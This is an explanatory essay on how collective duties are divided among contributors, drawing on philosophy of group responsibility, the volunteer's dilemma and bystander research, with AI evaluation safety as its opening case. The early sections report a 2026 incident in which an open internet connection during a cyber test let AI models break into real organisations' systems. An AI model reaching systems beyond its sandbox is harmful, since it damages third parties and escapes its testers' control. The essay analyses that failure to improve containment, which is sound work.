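# Dividing a shared duty of AI safety when no contributor knows its own part

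## The problem and the terms it needs

A collective duty is one that a group holds together, rather than one that each member holds separately. People invoke such a duty when they say that "we", "the industry" or "humanity" must keep artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Many organisations contribute to that safety, including companies that train AI models, other firms that test them, businesses and public bodies that use them, and governments that write rules. These organisations have no common procedure for deciding who does what, so any one of them can accept the duty and still not know its part.

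Checking a test environment is one example of a shared safety duty. Before releasing a model, a company often wants to know how well the model can break into computers. One common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the tester hides secret information on a machine in a simulated network and instructs the model to break in and retrieve it. The exercise is safe only if the simulated network has no route to the internet, because a model looking for weaknesses may otherwise find them on real machines. Somebody therefore has to check the connections before the test begins. The firm that built the network can do this. The company that owns the model can also ask to probe the network or read the records of earlier runs, and a public authority could demand proof that one of them has done the check. Each has some reason to think another has already dealt with it, and if they all leave it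 to someone else, nobody checks the connections.

Something close to this happened in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the company and an outside testing firm left internet access open without either knowing, and Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic named precautions on both sides that could have prevented this or made it less likely.

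Even if everyone concerned accepts a shared duty to keep such tests contained, that duty may not tell any of them what to do. An engineer who reads that "we must keep tests contained" learns what the group should achieve, but not whether to test the connection herself, call the other firm, or get on with her own work. How the parties ought to divide the work is a separate question, and they can get it wrong even when everyone has clear instructions. For example, a contract might require a testing firm of ten people to check everything at its own expense while a developer with a large security department checks nothing, which could be unfair or unsafe. Conversely, all sides may agree that whoever knows the network best should check it, but have no idea who that is.

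### Groups that can decide and groups that cannot

Much depends on what kind of group holds the duty. Rettig (2023), in *Complex Collective Duties & Action-Guidance*, follows other philosophers in separating groups that meet the conditions for agency, such as having a procedure for making decisions as a group, from collections of people that do not. A company or a state is a group agent because it can decide something as a body and assign tasks to its members. Humanity and "the affluent" are unstructured collectives, which cannot do this. The decision procedure can be simple, as in an example Rettig borrows from the philosopher Stephanie Collins, where three friends at a beach have to settle where to lay their towels and where to go for lunch.

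Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, illustrates the difference between organised and unorganised groups with a rescue at sea. Someone is struggling in the water beside a capsized dinghy. A lifeboat is ready, but it needs at least three people to operate it. If the lifeboat crew is there, its members take their usual positions and set off. If there are only bystanders, some of whom know how to operate such a boat, they can save the person and presumably have a duty to, but they must first work out who steers and who pulls the swimmer aboard. Schulz adds that the crew avoids this question only because somebody answered it earlier, when setting up the crew and assigning positions. Organised bodies don't always answer it well either. Responsibilities overlap or stay vague, as when a policy problem cuts across the portfolios of several cabinet ministers.

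AI companies, testing firms and regulators are group agents, but the AI industry as a whole is not, because it has no procedure for making decisions on behalf of every company and assigning tasks. Together, a company and the outside firm that tests its models fall somewhere in between. Each makes its own decisions and instructs its own staff. A contract connects them, but neither controls the other, and a task the contract leaves out is assigned to neither until they discuss it.

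Philosophers disagree about whether an unstructured collective can hold a duty. Rettig reports that Collins thinks it cannot, because only agents can have duties to act, and counting humanity as an agent would stretch the idea of agency until it was no longer useful. Bill Wringe replies that a duty must be addressable to somebody who can act, but not necessarily to the party that holds it, so humanity might hold a duty whose demands are addressed to individual people. "The industry must keep AI safe" is therefore at best a loose way of describing the duties of companies and people if Collins is right, but could be literally true if Wringe is. On either view, a company still can't tell from the sentence what to do. Rettig addresses this difficulty with a test on which a duty guides action only if its bearer can tell what type of action to perform.

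### From a collective duty to a share

A member's share of a collective duty is what that member must do because of it. Philosophers call this a contributory duty. Schulz's main example is a student Climate Society with a duty to organise a protest. To meet it, Aisha might have to get permission from the authorities, Betty to start a social media campaign and Carlos to paint a large banner. No member's share is to organise the protest, so the shares differ in content from the collective duty. They also depend on it, since Aisha must get permission only because she belongs to a society that ought to hold a protest. Her mother, who is not a member, has no such duty.

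The three students could also swap tasks. If Carlos went to the authorities and Aisha ran the campaign, the society would fulfil its duty just as well. Knowing the collective duty is therefore not enough to work out each student's share. That also requires a moral premise about who should do what, which Schulz calls a distributive scheme.

That missing premise is easy to overlook. What is true of a group taken together need not be true of anything in it, so the industry's duty to keep AI safe does not imply that a company in the industry has the same duty. Schulz shows that this kind of inference is invalid with an example from arithmetic. The set of even numbers has infinitely many members and 4 belongs to the set, but 4 does not have infinitely many members. People who miss this may assign a single company a task that no company can carry out alone. Others will notice that the conclusion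 is absurd and decide that there was never a collective duty. Schulz warns against this second mistake in particular, because the inference is at fault and the collective duty may be sound.

Some shares are themselves collective duties, because the members of a group can also be groups, as states are in an international organisation. Schulz notes that the duty must then be divided again within each member until it reaches individual people. A duty of the AI industry would have to pass to the companies, then to a department within each company, and then to the person who tests the connection. A company may therefore know exactly what its share is and still fail to do it because nobody inside the company has been given the job.

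### Doing the work and taking the blame

Before the next test, "Who is responsible for checking the network?" can mean "Who has to check it?" Responsibility in this forward-looking sense consists of duties. After an accident, the same question usually means "Who is to blame?", which is responsibility in the backward-looking sense. Schulz largely avoids the word because of this ambiguity, and points out that it can also refer to causing something or to legal liability.

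Duties and blame divide differently when people act together, as an example from Schulz shows. Debbie, an experienced blackmailer, could carry out a particular plot on her own. The plot involves a finite amount of work, so if she takes Emma as a partner and they share the work evenly, Debbie does only half of it. But she does not avoid half of the blame she would have deserved for doing it alone.

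The amount of work is fixed, so Debbie has less to do when Emma does more, but the total amount of blame does not seem to be fixed. Debbie still set out to have the victim blackmailed and helped bring it about, and Emma's doing the same doesn't change that. A minor accomplice may deserve less blame than a ringleader, but that is because of what the accomplice did, knew or intended. Adding more accomplices would not in itself reduce anyone's blame.

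The point also applies, with some care, to a missed safety check, because the parties allow a harm that none of them wanted. Two organisations can agree to check half of the connections each. If both know that the whole check is necessary and both skip it, there is no obvious reason to give each of them half of the blame, because either could have prevented all of the harm. If neither had reason to suspect a problem, perhaps neither deserves much blame, however bad the result. So a fair division of tasks is a poor guide to fault, and a finding of fault does not by itself determine who should do the checking next time.

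An organisation can also take on work without admitting blame. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the repairs after its 2026 incidents "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and attributed this to a culture of blameless review, in which people study a failure to fix the process, not to find culprits. This is a substantial promise about work, but it leaves open how much either company was at fault. If the testing firm took the same attitude, the two companies would duplicate some checks, which is usually a smaller problem than missing one.

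### The organisations involved

A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model. A deployer puts an AI system to use, such as a bank that uses one to handle customers' questions. An evaluator tests what a model can do or tends to do. An auditor is an outside party that checks whether a developer meets a standard or keeps its own commitments. A regulator is a public authority that sets or enforces binding rules.

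Not everyone uses these terms this way. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) use "deployer" only for the firms in the middle of the supply chain, which adapt a developer's model to a more specific purpose, and call the organisation that finally works with it the "user". They point out that the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, calls this user the "deployer" and the developer the "provider". In ordinary speech, people don't clearly distinguish evaluators from auditors either. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as people who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that create them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's own safety claims, following established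 practice for independent auditing in other industries, so the same people would both evaluate and audit.

All five words name roles, and an organisation can have more than one. Anthropic both develops models and evaluates them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government but works as an evaluator, and it is also responsible for its own containment. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter controls on internet access among the changes the institute made before resuming most of its tests. Saying that "the government" or "the developer" should check something can therefore leave it unclear which role the organisation should act in and which of its staff should do the checking.

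### Four questions for any case

We can ask the same four questions about a roadside accident, a fire in a block of flats and a law on AI.

The duty may belong to a group agent such as a company, to an unstructured collective such as "the industry", or to several parties who each hold it in full. The difference matters in practice because one can ask a company whether it has checked its network and expect a reply, while nobody can answer for "the industry" in the same way.

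To know its share of the duty, a contributor needs to know what has to be done, and often also whether someone else is already doing it. Reed and colleagues describe this knowledge as unevenly spread in AI, with no one having all of it. Developers know the limitations of their models but not how others will use them, while the organisations that use the models know their own purposes but may not know about weaknesses that arose earlier in the chain. Reed and colleagues conclude that regulators should not place the full burden on any single party, and should look at what each contributes, knows, controls and can prevent. Companies that buy AI tests have a similar gap in their knowledge. According to the SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, they depend on the evaluator's infrastructure, much of which they often cannot see.

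If a shared duty has been divided at all, a contract, a statute, a professional custom or an organisation chart may have divided it, or one person may simply have been standing nearest. Such divisions rest on assumptions. The SC Media commentary observes that security teams know how to list a test's targets, the systems that are off limits and the conditions for stopping, but that all these terms depend on the test environment behaving as both sides believe it does. Later arrangements may cover what such terms leave out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026 the company had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, including verifying the environment's isolation before each evaluation. Previously, the most anyone could say was that somebody should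 check, whereas the request specified who should do it, what they should check and by when.

A task may be left undone because nobody thought of it, because everyone thought of it but left it to others, or because somebody accepted it and then neglected it. More knowledge would help in the first case, and a clearer division of the work would help in the second. In the third, someone has to check whether the work was done and be able to act if it was not.

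## Strangers at an accident: when an unorganised group can know what to do

Ten people passing a road accident see a motorcyclist trapped under a car that has caught fire on one side. None of them can lift the car and pull him out alone, but together they can do it without undue risk to themselves. Anne Schwenkenbecher, in *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations*, takes the case from a newspaper report of a real accident in which bystanders lifted the car and saved the man. The passers-by were an unstructured collective with no leader, but they found out in time what each of them had to do.

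Schwenkenbecher uses the term "joint necessity" for tasks like this, which no one person can complete. Sometimes just enough people are available, and the task fails if anyone refuses to help. At other times there are more people than the task requires. If six people can lift the car and ten are standing around it, any one of them can walk away and the motorcyclist may still live. Each can truthfully say that the rescue doesn't depend on her and that she couldn't have done it alone. But if all ten walk away, something has gone badly wrong, and it is hard to say who had the duty to prevent it.

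### Whose duty it is

Virginia Held's influential paper *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) imagines seven strangers in a subway car. One attacks and strangles another while the other five do nothing, though two or more of them could very probably have overpowered the attacker without serious injury. Held argues that the five are morally responsible, as a group, for failing to act, because any reasonable person could see what action was needed and that it would do good.

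Her answer is different when the right action isn't obvious. Suppose the people around the burning car disagree about whether to lift it at once or put out the fire first, and the man dies while they argue. Held thinks it would be wrong to hold them responsible for not taking the better course, but they may still be responsible for not organising themselves into a group that could choose between the two.

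Held also thought that if a group is responsible for not doing something, so is every member, though perhaps to different degrees. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, finds it hard to say what each member is then responsible for. He changes the example so that the attacker is much stronger than any single passenger. No passenger could subdue him alone or has a duty to try, so failing to do either can't be what each passenger did wrong. Each could have tried to organise the others, but blaming them for not trying doesn't explain how the group is responsible for failing to stop the attack.

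Schmid also imagines a passenger who calls the police and asks the others for help, but finds that nobody will look at her. She did everything she could and deserves no blame, even though she belongs to a group that failed to stop the attack. Schmid concludes that if the passengers were jointly aware of what was happening, the failure belongs to the whole group, including her, but the blame passes to those who refused to help.

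Held's argument also faces the agency objection, Stephanie Collins's claim that only agents can have duties. Each of the ten people at the roadside is an agent, but none can free the motorcyclist alone. Unless the group is also an agent, the duty to free him seems to belong to no one.

Bill Wringe would reply that the ten hold the duty together and that each of them, being able to hear a shout and take hold of the car, has to respond to it. This is persuasive at the roadside, where everyone can tell what responding would involve. Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, resists Wringe's further claim that we should count a group as an agent because it has a duty. If we reasoned that way, Aas points out, we could no longer reject a supposed duty on the ground that no group can carry it out.

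Schwenkenbecher avoids the objection without adding an eleventh agent. She thinks several people can hold a duty together, just as two people can play a duet that neither can play alone. In her example, three people are available to lift a heavy table that takes two people to lift and has room for only two. They can't all be required to lift, because they would get in each other's way, and nothing about the situation determines which two should. Schwenkenbecher's solution is that all three together have a duty to ensure that two of them lift the table and the third keeps clear. Each person's share, whether lifting or keeping clear, follows once they have settled who does what.

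Aas goes further and argues that strangers can together be an agent, at least for as long as it takes to act. Suppose that people on a beach see a swimmer drowning, talk frantically about how to reach her, and run out of time. We would naturally say that they tried to save her. No one tried to save her alone, since each knew that was hopeless, so it seems that the group tried. Aas admits that this is only a presumption from ordinary speech, which could be confused, but he finds nothing in the usual theories of group agency that rules it out.

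### Duties to organise

Collins gives her own account of the beach case, in which the beachgoers can reach the swimmer only by forming a human chain. She agrees that each of them must do something, but she argues that because they cannot yet act as a group, each person's first duty is to help set up a way of coordinating. The duty to save the swimmer arises only when there is a group to hold it. Schwenkenbecher attributes a similar view to Holly Lawford-Smith. At the roadside, a duty to organise might require a passer-by to shout to the others, point to the free side of the car and count to three.

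This view is attractive partly because a duty to organise can guide a person who is still alone. She can't free the motorcyclist, but she can call the others over at once, so a duty to do that would pass Rettig's test.

The drawback of this view is that nobody has a duty to free the motorcyclist before anyone organises. If all ten stand still until he dies, each has failed to organise, but Schwenkenbecher notes that no one is to blame for not freeing him. Lawford-Smith accepts this drawback because she thinks the view's advantages outweigh it.

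Aas raises a related difficulty by imagining that everyone on the beach is so unforgivably lazy that any attempt to organise them would fail. Collins would say that each acted wrongly by not trying, but it is odd to require people to attempt something that cannot succeed. One could answer that a person can at least call out, whatever the others do, and that she rarely knows how they will react until she does. Real bystanders are usually in that position, so the difficulty matters less in practice than in Aas's example, where everyone's laziness is assumed.

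The theories hardly differ in what they require of someone standing beside the burning car. She should get the others' attention and take hold of the car, whether the duty belongs to the group, to the ten people jointly, or to each of them as a duty to organise. The choice of theory matters more afterwards, when people want to know whether the man's death was a failure of the group or only of the individuals in it.

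### Standing ready in case others act

A member also needs to know what to do when the others may not help. Aas begins with the simplest rule, that each member must do her part. In his example of a towing company, the owner provides the truck and a place to leave the cars, the dispatcher takes calls, and the driver tows the cars. If the owner has provided nowhere to leave them, the driver shouldn't do her part, because hitching up a car would be pointless.

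Lawford-Smith proposed that members must do their parts unless they reasonably believe that too few others will. The proposal
 was a response to Robert Goodin, who showed that a more obvious repair, requiring members to do their parts if the others do theirs, lets people off too easily. If nobody in the company cares about the job, nobody does anything, so nobody has to. Under Lawford-Smith's rule, members have a reason to find out what the others will do, and indifference is no longer an excuse.

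Aas tests her proposal on the bodyguards of Caligula, a Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. Only the guards can remove him, but no guard can do it alone, and spies make it impossible to plan. A guard who attacks alone will suffer horribly. The guards think their fellows are decent men who would probably join in, so none can reasonably believe the others will hold back. But none can be confident of support either, and it seems too much to ask any one of them to strike first.

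Suppose some guards are less decent than they look and would falter if an attack began. They are just as uncertain and inactive as the rest. Yet Aas thinks that only the guards who would falter are violating a duty, because they lack the willingness to act if the situation changes.

On Aas's account, a member of a group with a duty must do her part unless she reasonably doubts that enough others will do theirs and is prepared to act if that doubt goes away. He argues that this comes to much the same as a simpler requirement of conditional readiness, which is to be prepared to do one's part on becoming sufficiently sure that others will do theirs. Conditional readiness can include preparatory work. If people could act together only after finding a safe way to communicate, those who must be ready to act must also be ready to help find one.

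Aas proposes that the group has a duty when its members have a duty to be ready and their readiness would make it likely enough that the group acts. A group might not have a duty for several reasons. If the water is full of sharks, perhaps nobody has to be ready to go in. If too few of the beachgoers can swim, they can't be ready in the relevant sense. And if they share no language and the rescue needs careful coordination, they may all be ready and still unable to save the swimmer, in which case no one is to blame.

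In a paper in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, edited by Campbell and Torpman (2024), Vuko Andrić raises a puzzle about what exactly the members must be ready for. If the group's duty rests on its members' duties, it would be circular to describe theirs as duties to help the group do its duty. Calling the joint action "the best outcome" instead causes trouble for moral theories that don't always require bringing about the best outcome. This is a real problem for a theory of collective duties, but a passer-by can ignore it, because a man under a burning car is reason enough to be ready to help.

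A more practical weakness of readiness is that other people can't see it. Ten passers-by who are each waiting for someone else to start look like ten who don't care. Aas takes up Goodin's related point that if everyone's attitude is merely "I will if you will", nothing may ever happen. Somebody has to show that she is willing. A passer-by can do this by putting her hands on the car, and some AI companies do it by publishing a pledge that depends on what rivals do.

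### What makes the accident easy

Schwenkenbecher describes two ways a passer-by could think about the car. She could treat the others' behaviour as given, in which case she should lift if enough of them are going to lift, and otherwise call an ambulance. Or she could start from the best thing the people present could do together, which is to lift the car, and work out her own part from that. This second way of thinking, which Schwenkenbecher calls "we-reasoning", gives the passer-by a reason to recruit the others even before she knows whether they will help.

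We-reasoning works well here because each person can easily work out their own part from the joint action. Everyone can see the need, and can see that everyone else has seen it. The group is small enough for its members to talk. Anyone strong enough can take any free place along the side of the car, so their tasks are largely interchangeable and they need no distributive scheme beyond "fill the gaps". In Schulz's lifeboat example, by contrast, the bystanders had to find someone who could steer. Schwenkenbecher adds that the passers-by make the sacrifice only once, that they have no more urgent duties, and that the main moral theories all imply that they should help.

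Large groups often lack most of these features. People may never have heard of a problem, as many have never heard of antibiotic resistance, or they may know of it but wrongly think that nothing would help. They may reasonably disagree about the best solution, or be unable to find out what others are doing. An internet connection left open in a test of an AI model resembles the burning car only in that several parties could do something about it. Nobody can see it at a glance, and nothing about it indicates which firm should close it.

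A large number of people is not always an obstacle, however. Schwenkenbecher imagines two neighbours on opposite shores of a lake, where the local council has told every resident to keep waste water out of the water. The neighbours don't need to speak to each other, because each knows what to do and knows that the others have had the same instruction. Vaccination can work similarly for millions of people. Depending on the disease, around 90% of the population may need the vaccine to protect those who can't have it, and everyone who can safely be vaccinated has the same simple task.

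Cases are harder when tasks differ and nobody has the authority to assign them. Rettig thinks the duty to end global poverty fails as a guide under these conditions. Petersson, in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, observes that Held and the later philosophers Larry May and Torbjörn Tännsjö argue from small groups but also apply their conclusion to large-scale failures. Held's subway example can't support so broad a conclusion by itself, because the passengers could all see the attack and had little to work out. Schwenkenbecher concedes that large groups will usually need more organisation and leadership, and that without them they may have no collective duty.

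### When one helper would be enough

Even when everyone knows what to do, a group can fail because each person leaves it to the others. Andreas Diekmann analysed this in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose n people see a stranger collapse, and one phone call will save him. Each person values the rescue at b, no matter who calls. Whoever calls loses c, which is less than b. They simultaneously choose whether to call and can't talk to each other.

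A person who calls gets b − c for certain. One who doesn't call gets b unless all the others stay silent too. If each of the others stays silent with probability q, the chance that all n − 1 of them do is q^(n−1), so not calling is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. Now look for an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same q and no one could do better by changing. People will be willing to leave their choice to chance only if calling and not calling are worth the same:

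b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that nobody calls is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If the burden of calling is a fifth of the rescue's benefit to each person, c/b is 0.2, which gives the following results.

| People present | Chance that each one calls | Chance that nobody calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

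The stranger is about four times as likely to get no help when ten people are present as when two are. Yet all ten care about him, and each values his rescue five times as much as avoiding the effort of calling. They can still fail to help because a person's incentive to call depends only on the chance that all the others stay silent, and in equilibrium that chance is 0.2 however many others there are. Each person is therefore less likely to call in a larger group. As the group grows, the chance that nobody calls rises towards 0.2.

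The same game has better equilibria, in which one particular person always calls and the rest never do. Nobody would gain by changing, and the stranger always gets help. But there is one such equilibrium for each person present, and people who can't talk have no way to select one. A rule such as "the nearest person calls" would select one. Someone could also point at a man in a red coat and tell him to phone, which takes almost no effort and makes the call his responsibility.

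The model fits a phone call better than it fits the burning car. When one call is enough, nobody else needs to help once someone has made it. At the car, the first person to take hold makes the others' help more useful, so people are less tempted to stand back but more afraid of being the only one to help. Real bystanders can also often see one another, so someone who notices that nobody has moved can still step in.

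### What bystanders actually do

John Darley and Bibb Latané tested the effect of other people's presence in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students at New York University sat in separate rooms and discussed personal problems over an intercom. All the voices they heard were recordings, including that of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to choke, stammer and ask for help. Some participants thought they were alone with him on the intercom, some that one other person was listening, and some that four others were. Only one microphone worked at a time, so no participant could find out whether anyone else had gone for help.

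By the end of the seizure, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener had gone for help, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other and 31% of those who thought there were four others. The groups had only 13, 26 and 13 participants respectively. Those who had not reported the seizure still seemed concerned. Many were visibly nervous and asked the experimenter whether the young man was all right. They knew that somebody should help, but they did not know whether somebody already had.

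The experiment's numbers don't show that a victim is better off with fewer witnesses, although people often read it that way. If five real listeners had each gone for help with a probability of 31%, independently of one another, the chance that none of them went would have been about 16%. It would have been 14% for two listeners at 62% each, and it was 15% for the single listener. Each person was less likely to help in a larger group, as in the volunteer's dilemma, but the young man's chance of getting help would have stayed almost the same.

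Peter Fischer and colleagues combined later studies with the early ones in *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), a meta-analysis of 105 separate effects from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35), a small to moderate effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, when an attacker was present, and when stepping in risked physical harm. One explanation is that people recognise a dangerous emergency sooner. Another is that bystanders can give each other physical support, which the people around the burning car needed.

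In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues asked how often anyone at all steps in, which is closer to what a victim would want to know. They searched surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and South Africa for actions such as calming gestures, pulling an aggressor away, or comforting a victim. At least one bystander intervened in about nine conflicts out of ten, and usually several did. Someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present.

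The street footage is compatible with the laboratory results, because one person's chance of helping can fall as the group grows while the chance that somebody helps rises. If bystanders act independently, two who each help with a probability of 60% give an 84% chance that somebody helps, and ten at 30% each give a 97% chance. The volunteer's dilemma gives a more pessimistic prediction because it assumes that people adjust to the group's size in whatever way best serves their own interest. The footage suggests that people on the street don't do this.

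Nobody randomly assigned bystanders to the conflicts in the footage, so busy places may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Someone stepping in also doesn't mean the violence stopped. The conflicts happened in the open, where bystanders could see both the conflict and how others responded. The students in the seizure experiment could hear the emergency but not one another's responses, which is closer to the position of two firms that each assume the other has checked the network.

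## The duty to end global poverty: does it tell anyone what to do?

Philosophers and popular writers often claim that people together have a duty to end global poverty. Martha Nussbaum writes that everyone shares an obligation to bring about a world in which "all human beings have what they need". In *The Human Right to Subsistence and the Collective Duty to Aid* (2017), Violetta Igneski assigns the world's affluent people a duty to end extreme poverty. Rettig quotes both and asks what a person who accepts such a duty should do.

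A passer-by at the burning car could see what was needed and take any free place. Ending poverty takes many kinds of work. Rettig's examples include learning about poverty, making others aware of it, donating money, supporting certain political parties, reducing gender inequality and pressing for international action. If everybody only raised awareness, poverty would continue. Rettig uses the term "complex collective duty" for a duty that requires such different contributions from members of a large unstructured collective.

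### Rettig's argument

The argument has six steps:

1. A duty guides action only if, once a person has it, it is clear to her what type of action she should perform.
2. What defines a complex collective duty is an end, which the members should achieve together through different types of action.
3. Knowing the end does not tell a member which type of action is hers.
4. A group agent can settle this by assigning tasks to its members, but an unstructured collective has no procedure for doing so.
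5. So if the duty belongs to an unstructured collective, it is not clear to any member what type of action she should perform.
6. Complex collective duties of unstructured collectives therefore do not guide action.

Step 1 is the test of action-guidance. It gives only a necessary condition, so a duty could pass and still fail to guide anyone for another reason. Rettig supports it with the instruction "do X but without doing X", which can't guide anyone because nobody can tell what it requires.

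The test requires a duty to specify only a type of action, because no instruction could settle every detail. Rettig imagines a rule that requires Susan to donate 5% of her income to charities on the last day of every month. Even this rule leaves open how many charities she should choose, which ones, and whether she should pay online. A longer rule could answer those questions but would raise others, such as whether to pay before the evening. Following Onora O'Neill, Rettig holds that a duty gives people a reason to do a certain type of action, and that they have to use their own judgement to decide the rest.

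An individual's duty can easily guide action. If Susan must give food to someone in need, she knows what type of action to perform, whether she hands over some fruit or a piece of cake. But she may completely accept that all persons, including her, must end global poverty together and still wonder whether to donate, join a campaign, support a party or do something else.

A group agent's duty can also pass Rettig's test, although sometimes only after a delay. Suppose a charity must deliver food to a village. Its staff may not know their tasks at first, but they will once a manager asks one of them to buy the food and another to drive the lorry. The test allows for this delay because it requires clarity after somebody has the duty, but not necessarily at once. Humanity has no manager to assign tasks, so its members will not learn theirs by waiting.

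Rettig argues that Susan cannot simply use her judgement to decide what to do, because judgement selects a way of carrying out a type of action, and she needs to know the type first. He adds that if everyone followed their own judgement, there would be no reason to expect that their efforts would end poverty.

### Doing anything that helps

One way to repair the duty is to let each person make any contribution she likes. Rettig grants that the wording may then be clear, but he thinks the duty still doesn't help a person decide what to do, because she doesn't know which type of contribution to make. He also repeats that ending poverty requires different contributions, and that people who don't coordinate are unlikely to provide the right combination.

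Yet Rettig accepts that a duty to donate money to any charity passes the test. It is not obvious why "donate to any charity" should pass if "make any useful contribution" fails, since a donor also has thousands of options. Rettig also lists "help people in need" among the familiar instructions that specify a type of action, and a person can do that by cooking a meal, teaching a child to read or campaigning for a new law. "Do something that helps to reduce poverty" is hardly vaguer, so generality doesn't explain the difference either.

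Perhaps the difference is that "donate" describes what Susan does, while "make a useful contribution" describes her action by its effect. She knows how to donate and will know when she has done it. To make a useful contribution, she must first find out what would be useful, and she may never learn whether she succeeded. The distinction is principled but a matter of degree, because even giving food to someone in need requires knowing who is in need. It also depends on the person, since an experienced aid worker may know immediately what useful contribution she could make, while a student has no idea. The same duty would then pass the test for the aid worker but not for the student.

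Rettig's point about coordination is sound, but it concerns a different problem. Suppose ten friends each agree to bring a dish to a shared dinner, and all ten bring potato salad. Each friend knew what to do and did it, but the dinner went wrong because nobody had divided up the menu. Uncoordinated efforts against poverty could fail in the same way. That would show only that people can each carry out a clear task and still get a poor result together, and the test, as Rettig states it, does not require a good result.

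Some contributions add up without much coordination. *Massively shared obligations making a difference together*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere, argues that scattered people can make cumulative contributions to a shared goal, and that these contributions matter even if the people making them cannot fully solve the problem. Gifts of money for food often add up this way, since two gifts will usually feed more people than one. Building a clinic and training its nurses need more coordination, because each is of little use without the other. Letting people do anything that helps is therefore a better fix for a duty to reduce poverty than for a duty to end it.

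### Taking reasonable steps

Another solution comes from a debate about human rights. O'Neill had objected that people have no genuine human right to goods such as food unless it is clear who must provide them. In *On the Real World Duties Imposed on Us by Human Rights* (2009), Zofia Stemplowska replied that a person in need may claim help from anyone who has not taken "reasonable steps" to fulfil their duty. On this view, a collective duty to end poverty would require each of us to take reasonable steps towards ending it.

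Rettig objects that the phrase leaves open which type of step to take. It also leaves open how much to give up, since a reasonable step must leave room for a person's other legitimate commitments. He doubts that anyone could make the standard more exact, relying on Saladin Meckled-Garcia's argument that such a standard will either be too abstract to mean much or have to allow for every possible change in circumstances, which seems inconceivable.

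The complaint about how much to give up would also rule out a duty to donate money to any charity, which doesn't settle whether Susan owes ten pounds or a thousand. Rettig allows that this duty can guide action, so uncertainty about the size of a reasonable step cannot be what makes Stemplowska's version fail. The complaint about the type of step is stronger.

The word "reasonable" can still give guidance, however. Courts hold drivers and doctors to standards of reasonable care without listing every action in advance. A driver can usually work out what this requires from traffic rules, and a doctor from the practice of other doctors. Someone who wants to help end poverty has much less to go on, though some religious communities have customs such as giving a tenth of one's income. She can tell that doing nothing is not a reasonable step, but she may not be able to tell much more.

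### One task for everyone

The remaining repair gives everyone the same task, such as helping to organise a group that can act, or working for institutional reform. Rettig objects that this would make the collective duty redundant. If it only amounts to a long list of individual duties to organise, we could keep the list and drop the collective duty without losing anything important. In a note, he leaves open whether duties to organise can guide people, because philosophers disagree about what they involve.

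So Rettig's case against this repair does not depend on his test. A defender of collective duties could accept that a duty to organise guides action, and argue only about whether that duty comes from a collective one.

In *Collective Duties of Beneficence*, Igneski argues that people who are not yet organised have a duty as a group to prevent a harm when there is evidence that together they can prevent it, and when the members know this or should know it. The group's duty explains why each member has duties of her own. Igneski's *A Kantian Moral Response to Poverty* (2023) applies this kind of view to poverty. No individual can end poverty, or even make ending it a goal of her own, but people who join together can do much more. Igneski concludes that members of unstructured collectives have duties to help form effective group agents and to fulfil their shares of the collective duty.

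Her view gives Susan a first step, which is to help form an organisation that can then assign tasks. But Susan's share may remain unclear until it does, and "help form an effective group agent" is itself quite open, since she could join an existing charity, found a new one or campaign for an international agency. Collins, in *Beyond Individualism*, proposes that individuals have duties to signal that they are willing to coordinate with others. This duty is less demanding and easier to act on, since Susan could fulfil it by telling others that she will join if they do.

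Collins also denies that we need a group's duty to explain why individuals should organise. In *The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights* (2016), she considers two people who can save a drowning toddler only by coordinating. Each should take a step towards coordinating because the other will then probably do the same, and together they will probably save the child. The value and likelihood of that outcome are enough to explain what each should do. Rettig uses a similar argument of hers to reject the claim that we need collective duties as an explanation.

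The explanation is convincing for two people beside a pond, but weaker when one person's step makes almost no difference to whether enough others join in, as is usual with global problems. Schulz discusses this difficulty for climate change. One person's lifetime emissions arguably make no difference to the global climate, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has used this to argue against an individual duty to reduce them. Schulz replies that such a duty may be a share of a collective duty. If so, it would be a mistake to judge one person's reductions by their separate effects, because they matter as part of what people should do together.

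This supports Igneski's view for some contributions to ending poverty but not for others. One more signature on a petition may change nothing by itself, so a duty to sign could well depend on a collective duty. But giving food to a hungry person helps that person whatever anyone else does, so Susan would have a reason to do it even if humanity had no duties.

### No duty, or an unfinished one?

Failing the test could mean that there is no duty to end poverty, or only that somebody still has to work out what it requires. Rettig argues that if duties by definition guide action, then complex collective duties of unstructured collectives are not duties in the strict sense. He tentatively suggests that they might be morally desirable goals instead. In *Oughts and Cans*, Lichtenberg (2010) argues that the language of duty and obligation may not suit what well-off people should do about severe poverty,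 partly because such duties would demand so much, although she thinks a moral imperative remains.

Individual duties make the strong conclusion hard to accept. A father whose child is seriously ill must get the child well if he can, but he may not know whether to wait, phone a doctor or drive to a hospital. It would be odd to say that he has no duty until somebody advises him. Rettig could answer that the father does know what type of action to perform, which is to seek medical advice. But then a member of an unstructured collective could also start by finding out what others are doing and what remains to be done.

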